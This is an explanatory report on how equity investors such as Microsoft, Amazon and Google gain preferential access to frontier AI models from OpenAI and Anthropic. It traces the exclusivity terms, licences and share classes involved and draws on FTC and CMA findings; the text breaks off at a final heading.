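# Preferential access to frontier AI models through equity partnerships, and how it is governed

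## What is preferential access to a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Preferential access is any right to use, see inside, sell or build on such a model earlier, more deeply or more cheaply than its developer allows others to. As of early December 2026, the best-known holders of these rights also own part of the developer. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amazon and Google together owned 28 percent of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. All three investors are cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity and resell models on their platforms. Their investments came with commercial terms such as cloud purchases, licences and sales rights. An equity partnership is an investment joined to terms of this kind.

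When a company that owns part of a developer gets its models on better terms than others, several groups could be harmed. Rival cloud providers might lose customers because they cannot offer the same model. Other developers might find that the investor's computing capacity is already committed. A business that builds its product on a model might get the new version after a competitor does. The developer may also suffer if a shareholder uses what it learns to build a substitute. The public has a stake too, in what outside evaluators see when they test models independently of the developer and its investors.

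Any of this is hard to check because the terms are in private contracts. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal competition authority, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), is one of the few accounts by people who had read the contracts. FTC staff had to aggregate or anonymise much of the information to protect trade secrets, and they took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

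Stock market rules have since forced companies to disclose a little more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed for its listing and found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out, including chip prices, the revenue targets that unlock some of Google's funding, and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's. Rivals can therefore see that special terms exist, but not how favorable they are.

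### From chips to applications

FTC staff describe the AI industry as a stack of four layers. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the specialised chips at the bottom, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. Cloud providers put those chips in data centres and rent them out. Developers use the rented capacity to train models on huge collections of text and images, and then to run those models, which is called inference. The top layer is the applications people use, such as chatbots, coding tools and voice assistants.

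Amazon, for example, occupies several layers at once. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has run a telephone assistant on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for reaching many developers' models. Amazon collects the customer's payment on such sales and keeps a fee. Anthropic then spends part of its income in Amazon's data centres, and has committed to spend at least $110 billion there between May 2026 and April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon also held 14.6 percent of Anthropic at the listing, so it shares in any gain in the company's value. It also sells its own family of models, Nova, which competes with Claude. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives these figures and quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners,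 and competitors".

Both parties earn substantial revenue from this business. Sales through the cloud providers' marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Microsoft earned about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, nearly 11 percent of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Weeks later, Microsoft released its own models, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

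Overlapping roles matter more when something in the chain is scarce, because whoever allocates it can favour the companies it part-owns. In 2023 developers reported waiting months for AI chips on the major clouds, and one cloud provider in the FTC's study wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of capacity. ProMarket, a competition policy publication, raises the worry about favouritism with Nvidia, which has bought into several of its own customers, but found no public evidence that Nvidia has favoured them.

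There is also a decent case for the partnerships. At least one company in the FTC's study thought only a few companies could build models beyond the existing state of the art, and that developers needed cloud partners to get enough computing power. Developers also received discounts, engineering help and a route to corporate customers. Without a rich partner, a developer might not have produced a frontier model at all, in which case outsiders would be no better off.

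### Holding a model and holding a stake

Companies hold models in different ways, and a useful thing to ask about each is how easily the developer can take the model back.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs, once it has shared them. A company with the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but in January 2025 none of the companies in the FTC's study did so for its flagship models.

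A licence to intellectual property gives its holder a contractual right to use the developer's technology for a set period. It may cover training methods, source code and finished models, which makes it far more valuable than access to a chatbot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared overnight, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

Most customers can use a frontier model only through a paid interface, usually an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to a server and gets an answer back, while the model's weights stay on the server. The developer can raise the price, cap the volume or end the service. In mid-2025, while OpenAI was in talks to buy the coding-assistant startup Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude.

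Stakes vary just as much. The share classes in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) make a good illustration:

- Class A shares, the ones on public sale, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares have the same economic rights and no vote, except where the law requires one. Strategic business partners hold most of them. They generally turn into Class A shares on a sale to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could sell somebody else a vote that it cannot cast.
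- One Class F share, which belongs to a company the founders set up, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters.
- Class T shares let a trust of financially disinterested trustees choose a majority of the board.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender may exchange for shares. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes and exchanged some of them for non-voting preferred stock in early 2026, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), which draws on Amazon's accounts. The remaining notes convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12 percent. Lichtenberg reports that full conversion would raise the stake to 23.6 percent. An investor's potential stake can therefore be much larger than the share register shows.

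A shareholder without a vote can still have other kinds of influence over a developer. It still profits when the developer does well, and it keeps any rights its contracts give it. FTC staff found that at least one partnership gave the cloud provider's executives a right to consult with the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024.

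### A ladder of access

Between the paying public and an investor with a licence there are several intermediate rights. Roughly from shallowest to deepest, they are:

1. Public interface: anyone who pays and accepts the terms can use the model, as Snap did when it built its My AI feature on OpenAI's API.
2. Parity clause: the partner gets a model as soon and in as good a form as the developer's own customers. One contract in the FTC's study stopped the developer from releasing a new model by itself before launching it on the partner's cloud.
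3. First release: the partner gets products before other sellers. Under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026, its products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.
4. Exclusive resale: only the partner may sell the product, or some version of it. Before the April 2026 terms, OpenAI was not free to serve all its products through any cloud it liked.
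5. Custom models: the developer adapts a model to one partner's needs, for example by training it further on that partner's data to run a voice assistant.
6. Pre-release testing: a chosen body examines a model before launch. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give US agencies early access for security review, according to a company blog post, Baikal Server's *What Google, Microsoft, and xAI’s Early AI Model Access Deal Means*.
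7. Licence to the underlying technology: the partner may use the developer's intellectual property itself. Microsoft has such a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, now without exclusivity.

The order is only approximate. A government tester sees a model very early but gets no right to sell it, while a reseller with exclusive rights may know almost nothing about how the model works. Parity is also a form of preference, because the developer promises it to a particular partner. One cloud provider told the FTC that it had sought parity on release dates (its "core ask"), features, prices, sales commissions and marketing. A cloud provider without such promises gets the model whenever the developer decides.

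Investors tend to hold several levels of access at once, and their equity can depend on the commercial deal. For example, InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported that a $35 billion commitment by Amazon to invest in OpenAI lapses if the two companies' collaboration agreement ends.

Investors also get information about their partner's business, which does not fit on the ladder and which ordinary customers cannot buy. FTC staff found that one cloud provider looked at its partner's weekly revenue trends, and that at least one planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. In one partnership, employees moved between the two companies and spent most of their time with the other company.

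### Four reasons to ration

A developer may refuse a company access to a model for reasons unrelated to who owns the developer. This section distinguishes four grounds for rationing access, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to look at what would change the developer's decision.

The ground for preferential access is ownership if the access requires a stake or a contract attached to one, and price if money alone would secure it. For example, developers sell subscription tiers with higher limits and early previews, and cloud providers give large discounts to customers who commit to spending over several years. The two grounds are hard to distinguish in practice. FTC staff saw some discounts that were much larger than certain advertised ones, but could not tell whether the partners received them as investors or as bulk buyers, because the staff did not know what other large customers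 had negotiated privately.

Security is a separate reason to limit access, because a paying customer can still misuse a model. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model widely and used it with partners to find and close software vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. In a restricted release like this, the developer supplies a model only to organisations it has selected. The developer judges which organisations are safe, and outsiders have little evidence for checking that judgement. If some of the selected organisations are also shareholders, they could have been chosen for security reasons or because of their stake, and only the selection criteria could show which.

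The fourth ground is government order, which neither the developer nor its investors can overrule. *The great segmentation*, by the venture investor Tunguz, lists export restrictions, nationality screening and specialised model tiers among the tools governments use to control who runs frontier models. Governments may also make a request instead of issuing an order. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger a model's release over security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. With a request, the developer is still formally responsible for the choice, which matters if a customer later complains about being left out.

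### Three legal routes

No competition statute mentions preferential access to AI models, so an authority that objects to a deal has to use general law. Merger control lets it review, and sometimes block, the purchase of shares in or influence over another company. In the UK, this power begins at "material influence", which is less than control. Rules on agreements prohibit contracts between separate companies that unduly restrict competition, so they can cover an exclusivity or parity clause even if no shares have changed hands. Rules on dominant firms prohibit a company that already has substantial market power from using it to exclude rivals, which in some circumstances includes refusing to supply them.

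## How did Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI begin and end?

Microsoft held some form of exclusive rights over OpenAI's technology from July 2019 until April 2026. It gave them up in stages, starting in January 2025, and got something in return each time.

*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives the most detailed public account of the early contracts. CMA staff read the contracts while investigating whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but the CMA blacked out many sums and clauses in the decision, so some terms are known only in outline.

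### The investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023

On 22 July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion, become its exclusive cloud provider and be its "preferred partner" for selling its technology (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power and had chosen to license some of its technology because it thought building a product to raise the money would change its focus. It would also move its services to Azure, and the two companies would build supercomputers together (Microsoft, 2019).

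The contract gave Microsoft more than "preferred" status. According to the CMA, it put Microsoft in sole charge of selling new technology from the partnership. OpenAI nevertheless opened its own paid API in June 2020, and how that fitted the contract is not public. That September, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3, then its most powerful model, to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Other companies kept their access through the API.

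Microsoft invested again in March 2021. The CMA redacted the amount, but it put the first three rounds at $13 billion in total. The first and third were $1 billion and $10 billion, so the second was about $2 billion. The revised contract let OpenAI do some of the selling itself.

The $10 billion came in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, with a contract that ran until 2030. Microsoft's total investment is usually given as "over $13 billion". Game Industry Library (2026), summarizing a Microsoft filing, reports that the company had committed $13 billion and paid $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025. GeekWire puts the investment at $13.8 billion. The difference may come from a further sum that Microsoft invested in October 2024, which the CMA also redacted.

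### What "exclusive" covered

Four terms in the 2023 contract mattered most to outsiders:

- OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure. It also had to buy a series of dedicated supercomputers from Microsoft.
- Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI kept identical rights for itself, and sole rights to certain technology, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a human across most work.
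- OpenAI had to disclose certain information to Microsoft. What it had to disclose is one of the passages the CMA blacked out.
- Each company paid the other a share of its revenue from OpenAI's technology.

Businesses could buy access to OpenAI's models from either OpenAI or Microsoft. Either way, their requests went to a Microsoft data centre, because Azure was the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's research, API and products (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft (2023) presented each company's right to sell independently as a benefit of the deal. But the two companies shared revenue, so each earned something from the other's sales, which probably reduced competition between them.

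Rival cloud providers could not resell OpenAI's models. A business that kept its data and software with Amazon could either send its requests to a competing cloud or use another developer's model on Amazon's. It is less clear how much this hurt Amazon or Google. Customers who answered a CMA survey thought OpenAI's models were the best available, but as of January 2025 the CMA had not found that access to models was a strong reason for choosing a cloud provider.

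The contract also affected OpenAI's work with other companies. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company seems to have built its product on OpenAI's public API instead. The CMA also found that Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computing supply had affected its ability to work with some companies that used other clouds. However, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to put ChatGPT features into Apple's devices.

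Despite this, Microsoft had little formal say in how OpenAI was run. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, got less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within days. The licence probably made the staff's threat more credible, because Microsoft already had rights to the technology they would have continued developing there.

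### The clause on artificial general intelligence

The exception for AGI dates from the first deal, in which OpenAI offered to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. Its stated mission was to make sure AGI benefited everyone, which would have been hard to reconcile with an exclusive licence for one investor.

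The difficulty was deciding when AGI had arrived. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could make that decision, according to Fortune (2025), which reports that OpenAI later publicly defined AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Particle News, a news aggregator, instead describes the earlier trigger as a financial measure of $100 billion. The contract is private, so it is hard to say whether one account is wrong or both tests applied.

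The AGI clause gave the two companies opposite incentives. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could have kept its newest and most valuable technology out of Microsoft's licence. Microsoft was spending billions on access it might lose just when that access became most valuable. The vague definition did little harm in 2019, when nobody was close to meeting it, but it became a commercial risk as the models improved.

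### First refusal, January 2025

On 21 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had replaced part of its exclusivity with a right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. If Microsoft supplied only part of that capacity, OpenAI could get the rest elsewhere but could not use it to run its API. Microsoft separately approved extra capacity that OpenAI wanted to build, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to invest an initial $100 billion. In return, OpenAI committed to large new purchases from Azure.

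This let rival providers such as Oracle sell computing capacity to OpenAI, but they still could not sell OpenAI's models to anyone else. Customers would have noticed little, since the API still ran only on Azure.

### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI had been a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their investment and any excess went to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and Microsoft's capped interest became a stake in the new company. Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October that its stake was about 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, and would have been 32.5 percent without OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

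The new contract divided Microsoft's licence into parts with different end dates:

- For models and products, Microsoft's rights ran through 2032 and now included models built after AGI, with safety guardrails.
- For research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, they ran until 2030 or until a panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. This category included models that OpenAI built only for research or its own internal use.
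- Microsoft had no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models did not count as research, so Microsoft's rights to them did not depend on the earlier date. These rights gave Microsoft much deeper access than any API customer has. Its rights to internal models went further, because outsiders might not even know those models existed.

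An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration would no longer end Microsoft's access to new models, but it would still end the exclusivity, the shared revenue and the research rights. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power, which the companies set well above what leading models then needed.

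In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. By comparison, Azure's annual revenue first passed $100 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026).

Rival clouds could now compete for OpenAI's training work without Microsoft having first choice. They could also provide the API to US national security customers, the first buyers exempt from the Azure requirement. OpenAI could release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which customers can run anywhere. Ordinary businesses still had to use the API through Azure, including any API products OpenAI developed jointly with another company.

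### Amazon and the end of exclusivity

On 27 February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal that also covered cloud services. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that their contract had not changed and that Azure was still the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs.

A stateless interface handles each request separately, so the customer's software has to send all the relevant background every time. A stateful system keeps a record of what an AI agent has done, so the agent can resume after an interruption or wait for a person to approve a step. OpenAI argued that agents doing real work need a stateful system. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, the distinction also mattered legally, because a stateful environment fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right. Amazon could therefore host the environment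 in which an agent kept its records, but Azure would handle any stateless call the agent made to an OpenAI model. Amazon's customers would have been using Microsoft's data centres without buying anything from Microsoft.

This arrangement lasted two months. On 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the terms that apply today. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI's rate stays at 20 percent, according to a CNBC source cited in Quartz (2026).

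OpenAI's payments also no longer depend on its technical progress. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone. That is clearly true of the payments but less certain for the research rights, which the April announcement does not mention.

Rival cloud providers could now offer OpenAI's models, which was a large change for them. The head of Amazon's cloud business had recently reported fast-growing customer interest in OpenAI's products, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. A business that already uses Amazon's cloud can now buy OpenAI's models without sending its data to a second cloud, and can compare offers from more sellers.

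Other clouds may still have to wait for OpenAI's newest products. Under the terms OpenAI announced in April, its products reach Azure first, except where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Neowin paraphrases the exception as applying if Microsoft cannot support a product or chooses not to, so either condition would be enough. Read literally, the exception requires both, and Microsoft could keep its priority for a product it was not yet able to run. The companies have not published how long Azure's head start lasts. A day would hardly matter to most customers, but three months could decide which cloud a company picks for a new project.

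### Why Microsoft gave it up

A shortage of computing capacity is the best-documented reason for the first step. The CMA found that the companies changed their arrangements in January 2025 in light of OpenAI's fast-growing demand for computing power, which had already forced them to sign additional agreements. Microsoft first gave up exclusivity over training and research, which use a lot of chips and bring in no customers, but kept its exclusive right to host the API for another 15 months. That right was mainly about sales, so something other than a capacity shortage probably ended it.

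Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI is the most likely reason Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API ended. The CMA concluded that OpenAI had already become less dependent on Microsoft's money after raising $6.6 billion in October 2024 from a group that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. Amazon's investment was far larger, and it came with a cloud deal that Microsoft's exclusive right hindered, so OpenAI had a strong reason to get that right removed.

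Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. Marketing Edge, citing Reuters, describes the April agreement as a way to resolve legal tension over Amazon's role. In their February joint statement, however, the two companies wrote that collaborations like Amazon's were "always contemplated" under their contract. A private dispute could well have sped up the April agreement, but neither company has said so.

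The evidence that pressure from regulators prompted the January 2025 changes is weaker. The changes came six weeks before the CMA closed its inquiry, and the CMA cited them when it found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Microsoft had a motive to loosen the contract before that decision, but OpenAI's need for computing capacity would also explain the timing.

Microsoft's in-house frontier models look more like a result of its looser agreement with OpenAI than a cause of it. Microsoft had built smaller models for years, but it presented its frontier models in June 2026, after it had gained the right to pursue AGI on its own. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) links them to the rewritten agreement. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and in July 2026 reported a $3.2 billion quarterly gain on that investment.

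Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that in the April deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. Microsoft may also have needed the exclusivity less by then. Corden (2026) reports in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* that around 70 percent of Microsoft's AI business depended on OpenAI in August 2026. Microsoft therefore has a lot to gain when OpenAI grows, even if some of the growth comes through Amazon.

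### What Microsoft still has

The April terms still appear to be in force as of early December 2026. They leave Microsoft with several things that no other cloud provider is publicly known to have.

Microsoft's most important remaining advantage is its licence. Amazon can now sell OpenAI's models, but Microsoft can build them into its own products through 2032, and under the October 2025 terms its rights extend to the weights and the code for fine-tuning. Microsoft also gets new products first.

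Microsoft may earn money when its rivals sell OpenAI's models. According to the February joint statement, the revenue shared with Microsoft had always included income from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. The April announcement kept the percentage the same and does not indicate any change in the kinds of income that count. If those are also the same, Microsoft receives part of what OpenAI earns through Amazon until the payments reach a cap, which the companies have not disclosed.

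Microsoft is also still a major shareholder in OpenAI. Its last published stake was about 27 percent, at the end of December 2025, and OpenAI's later funding rounds have probably reduced it.

So far the end of exclusivity has not reduced Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports $24.1 billion for the year to June 2026. In the following quarter, the first full one under the new terms, Microsoft booked $10 billion from OpenAI, about two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) notes that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. The OpenAI totals combine its spending on Azure with its revenue-share payments, and Microsoft does not publish its profit margin on either.

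## What do Amazon, Google and other investors receive?

Outsiders know less about the other investors' contracts than about Microsoft's with OpenAI. The broadest official account is the FTC's staff report of January 2025, which covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Anthropic's commitments to spend on Amazon's and Google's clouds have since grown from at least $7 billion to at least $231 billion, but the report is still the main source on rights that companies rarely announce, such as access to a partner's technology and customer data.

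### How the FTC studied the contracts

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency compel companies to answer questions and hand over documents, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024, the FTC ordered the five companies to provide their agreements and side letters, their reasons for each deal, and papers written for senior managers since 2022 about exclusivity or privileged access. It also asked how much each company influenced its partner's decisions on product launches, prices and hiring. The companies sent material until September 2024.

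Staff sent no orders to rival cloud providers, other developers or customers, so they could describe what the partners had agreed and hoped to gain, but not how the deals affected anyone else. They listed possible harms to competition without measuring them, and two commissioners partly dissented from the report, according to the law firm Troutman (2025).

Staff had to anonymise much of the material, so they usually wrote that "at least one" partnership or "multiple" partnerships had a right. The study covered only three partnerships, one of them Microsoft's, so any right found in "multiple" partnerships must be in Amazon's deal with Anthropic, Google's, or both. A right found in "at least one" could be in any of the three.

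### Shares, revenue and influence

All three partnerships gave the cloud provider shares in the developer or a right to some of its profits. In multiple partnerships, the companies also shared revenue. According to press reports that the staff cite, this included revenue from the developer's own API. If so, a cloud provider could earn money even when a customer bought directly from the developer instead of through the provider's marketplace.

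At least some of the companies recognised that the cloud provider might one day buy its partner outright, but others were less open to the idea.

Rights to influence the developer were less common, or at least staff were less specific about them. At least one partnership included a right to consult the developer, and at least one, possibly the same one, included a right to advance notice of its decisions. Companies had used these rights to different degrees. Microsoft had the most visible links. It had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, and Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies for more than three years, until 2023.

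Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares give them no comparable formal role at Anthropic, so any right to be consulted would have to come from a separate contract.

### Parity and exclusivity

Some of the agreements gave the cloud provider exclusive or preferential treatment, and others required parity. Multiple partnerships restricted the developer's freedom to share the partnership's benefits with other cloud providers. At least one of Anthropic's contracts must therefore have contained such a restriction, although both Amazon and Google were selling Claude at the time. The restriction might have covered custom features, marketing or jointly designed technology, but the public version of the report does not specify which.

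The parity clause in at least one partnership barred the developer from releasing models on its own first and from reserving a substantially better version for customers who bought directly. The clause protected customers who wanted to stay with their existing cloud provider. It also took away the developer's best means of persuading them to leave the provider's marketplace, where the provider could collect a fee.

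One company told the FTC that a developer intended to put its partner's platform ahead of the developer's own services. At least one partnership let the provider call itself the developer's primary cloud provider, which is valuable advertising. One provider wrote that its association with a well-known developer had attracted other customers who wanted to train large models.

### Technology, engineers and data

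Multiple partnerships gave the cloud provider access to some of the developer's core technology, which staff said included models, training methods and source code. In certain cases the provider could test or commercialise it. Amazon, Google or both therefore had some such access to Anthropic's technology by September 2024. The extent of that access is much less clear. It could have been little more than hosting Claude for resale, or something like Microsoft's licence.

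The providers had different plans for what they learned. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" to becoming a serious developer of frontier models, which would make it a competitor of its partner. At least one saw its partnership as a substitute for building models, and its executives agreed that paying for both made little sense. That plan would keep the provider dependent on its partner. One company's internal documents mentioned the risk that cloud providers would "clone" their partners' research.

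At least one partnership included embedded engineers, whom one company called "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. A licence can list the files and code a partner may use, but it is much harder to limit what an engineer remembers after months on a partner's team.

At least one provider expected to develop its own models faster by training them on its partner's outputs. Training on a stronger model's answers is a relatively cheap way to reproduce some of its abilities, and developers' ordinary terms usually forbid customers from building competing models this way. Another provider expressed interest in getting its partner's data directly. At least one developer, in turn, sought or planned to seek training data from its partner's products.

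At least one contract required the partners to exchange financial and performance data, and at least one provider could see how many customers used the developer's own API. One provider described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that would show what AI infrastructure customers would need several years ahead. Such forecasts help a company decide where to build data centres and which chips to put in them.

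Providers can get some of this information without owning shares. Each runs a marketplace where customers choose among many developers' models, so it can see which ones they use, including models from companies in which it has no stake. At least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of outside models and based business decisions on the comparison. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus that cloud providers have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate" and could use what they learn to compete with Anthropic.

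Multiple providers also worked with their partners on chip design. Developers that train on a provider's chips find flaws and suggest improvements, which gives the provider better chips to rent to other customers. At least one provider also wanted to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. Once a developer has adapted its software to a chip, switching to another is expensive. Amazon and Google offered their Trainium and TPU chips only through their own clouds, and Amazon's software for Trainium did not work with other companies' chips. Even changing clouds can be slow. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Azure 17 months after it agreed to do so.

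### Amazon's deal with OpenAI

Amazon announced its partnership with OpenAI on 27 February 2026. It would invest $15 billion first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". The announcement did not specify the conditions. The $35 billion commitment lapses if the cloud partnership ends, so the size of Amazon's stake depends partly on the partnership that also gives it products to sell.

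Amazon did not announce what percentage of OpenAI it would own. InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion before the $110 billion funding round and $840 billion after it. At the $840 billion valuation, Amazon's full $50 billion would buy roughly 6 percent, and the first $15 billion a little under 2 percent. These figures are rough because Amazon may get different terms on the later money.

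The announcement gave Amazon three kinds of commercial access. It would run a jointly developed system in which AI agents keep a record of their work. Its developers would be able to use customised OpenAI models in Amazon's own consumer products. And its cloud would be the exclusive third-party distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of agents. (Frontier is a product name here and has nothing to do with the general term "frontier model".)

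The models that OpenAI customises for Amazon are closer to preferential access in the everyday sense than anything Amazon can resell. A competing retailer can pay for OpenAI's standard models, but presumably not for the versions customised for Amazon. Amazon did not say whether OpenAI may do similar work for Amazon's competitors. It also did not announce any right to OpenAI's weights or research methods, so its access appears much more limited than Microsoft's.

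Amazon's exclusive right to distribute Frontier prevents other companies from reselling it, but OpenAI can still sell it directly. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, customers who bought it from Amazon would run it on Bedrock, while those who bought it from OpenAI would use Azure. Google's cloud business, for example, could not resell Frontier, but its customers could still buy it from OpenAI. Amazon did not say how long the exclusivity would last.

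Two months later, OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud. Amazon responded immediately, offering OpenAI models in preview from 28 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reports that Amazon also launched a preview of the agent system promised in February, now called Bedrock Managed Agents.

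Amazon's exclusivity over Frontier probably survived the April changes, because it comes from a different contract. Microsoft gave up its own power to stop OpenAI from using other clouds, but that did not release OpenAI from its promise to Amazon. Directions on Microsoft still described Amazon as Frontier's exclusive third-party distributor when it analysed the changes. There is no public confirmation that the exclusivity was still in force in early December 2026.

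### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Amazon would invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites Amazon's accounts for a total of $18 billion by the autumn, so Amazon had apparently paid about $5 billion of the later money. Amazon currently holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic. It could hold more, but it chose not to waive the limit on converting its notes when Anthropic went public. Conversion would have given it more of any future gains but no vote.

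Google had publicly invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic by the time of the FTC report. Its contract capped its stake at 15 percent, and court documents showed that it held about 14 percent, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more. Rijo found that the contracts allow $30 billion of Google's funding to depend on Anthropic's revenue. By the listing, Google had invested about $33 billion, including roughly $10 billion for shares at the offer price, and held 13.4 percent.

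So far, the largest benefit to Amazon and Google has been the rise in Anthropic's value. At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, together roughly $260 billion more than they had paid. Reselling Claude brings in far less. Lichtenberg reports that fees to cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. However, the gains on the shares are mostly unrealized, whereas the marketplaces collect their fees as customers buy.

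Neither Amazon nor Google has a publicly known exclusive right to sell Claude. Customers can buy it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or directly from Anthropic. Business Chief's *How US$25bn from Amazon Can Advance Anthropic's AI Strategy* notes that Anthropic named Amazon its primary cloud provider in 2023 and its primary training partner in 2024, but also signed agreements with Amazon's competitors. Primary status may bring Amazon a larger share of Anthropic's business, but it does not prevent Anthropic from dealing with other cloud providers.

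Anthropic may also be becoming less dependent on its investors' marketplaces, which produced 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 but 44 percent over the first nine months. If Anthropic calculated both figures the same way, the share must have fallen noticeably in the third quarter, though one quarter is too little to establish a trend.

The public does not know whether Amazon or Google still has a parity clause, or whether either may use Claude's outputs or study its training methods. The FTC's findings make it likely that some rights of this kind existed in 2024, but Anthropic has since renegotiated much larger deals with more bargaining power.

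### Microsoft, Nvidia and the other chip companies

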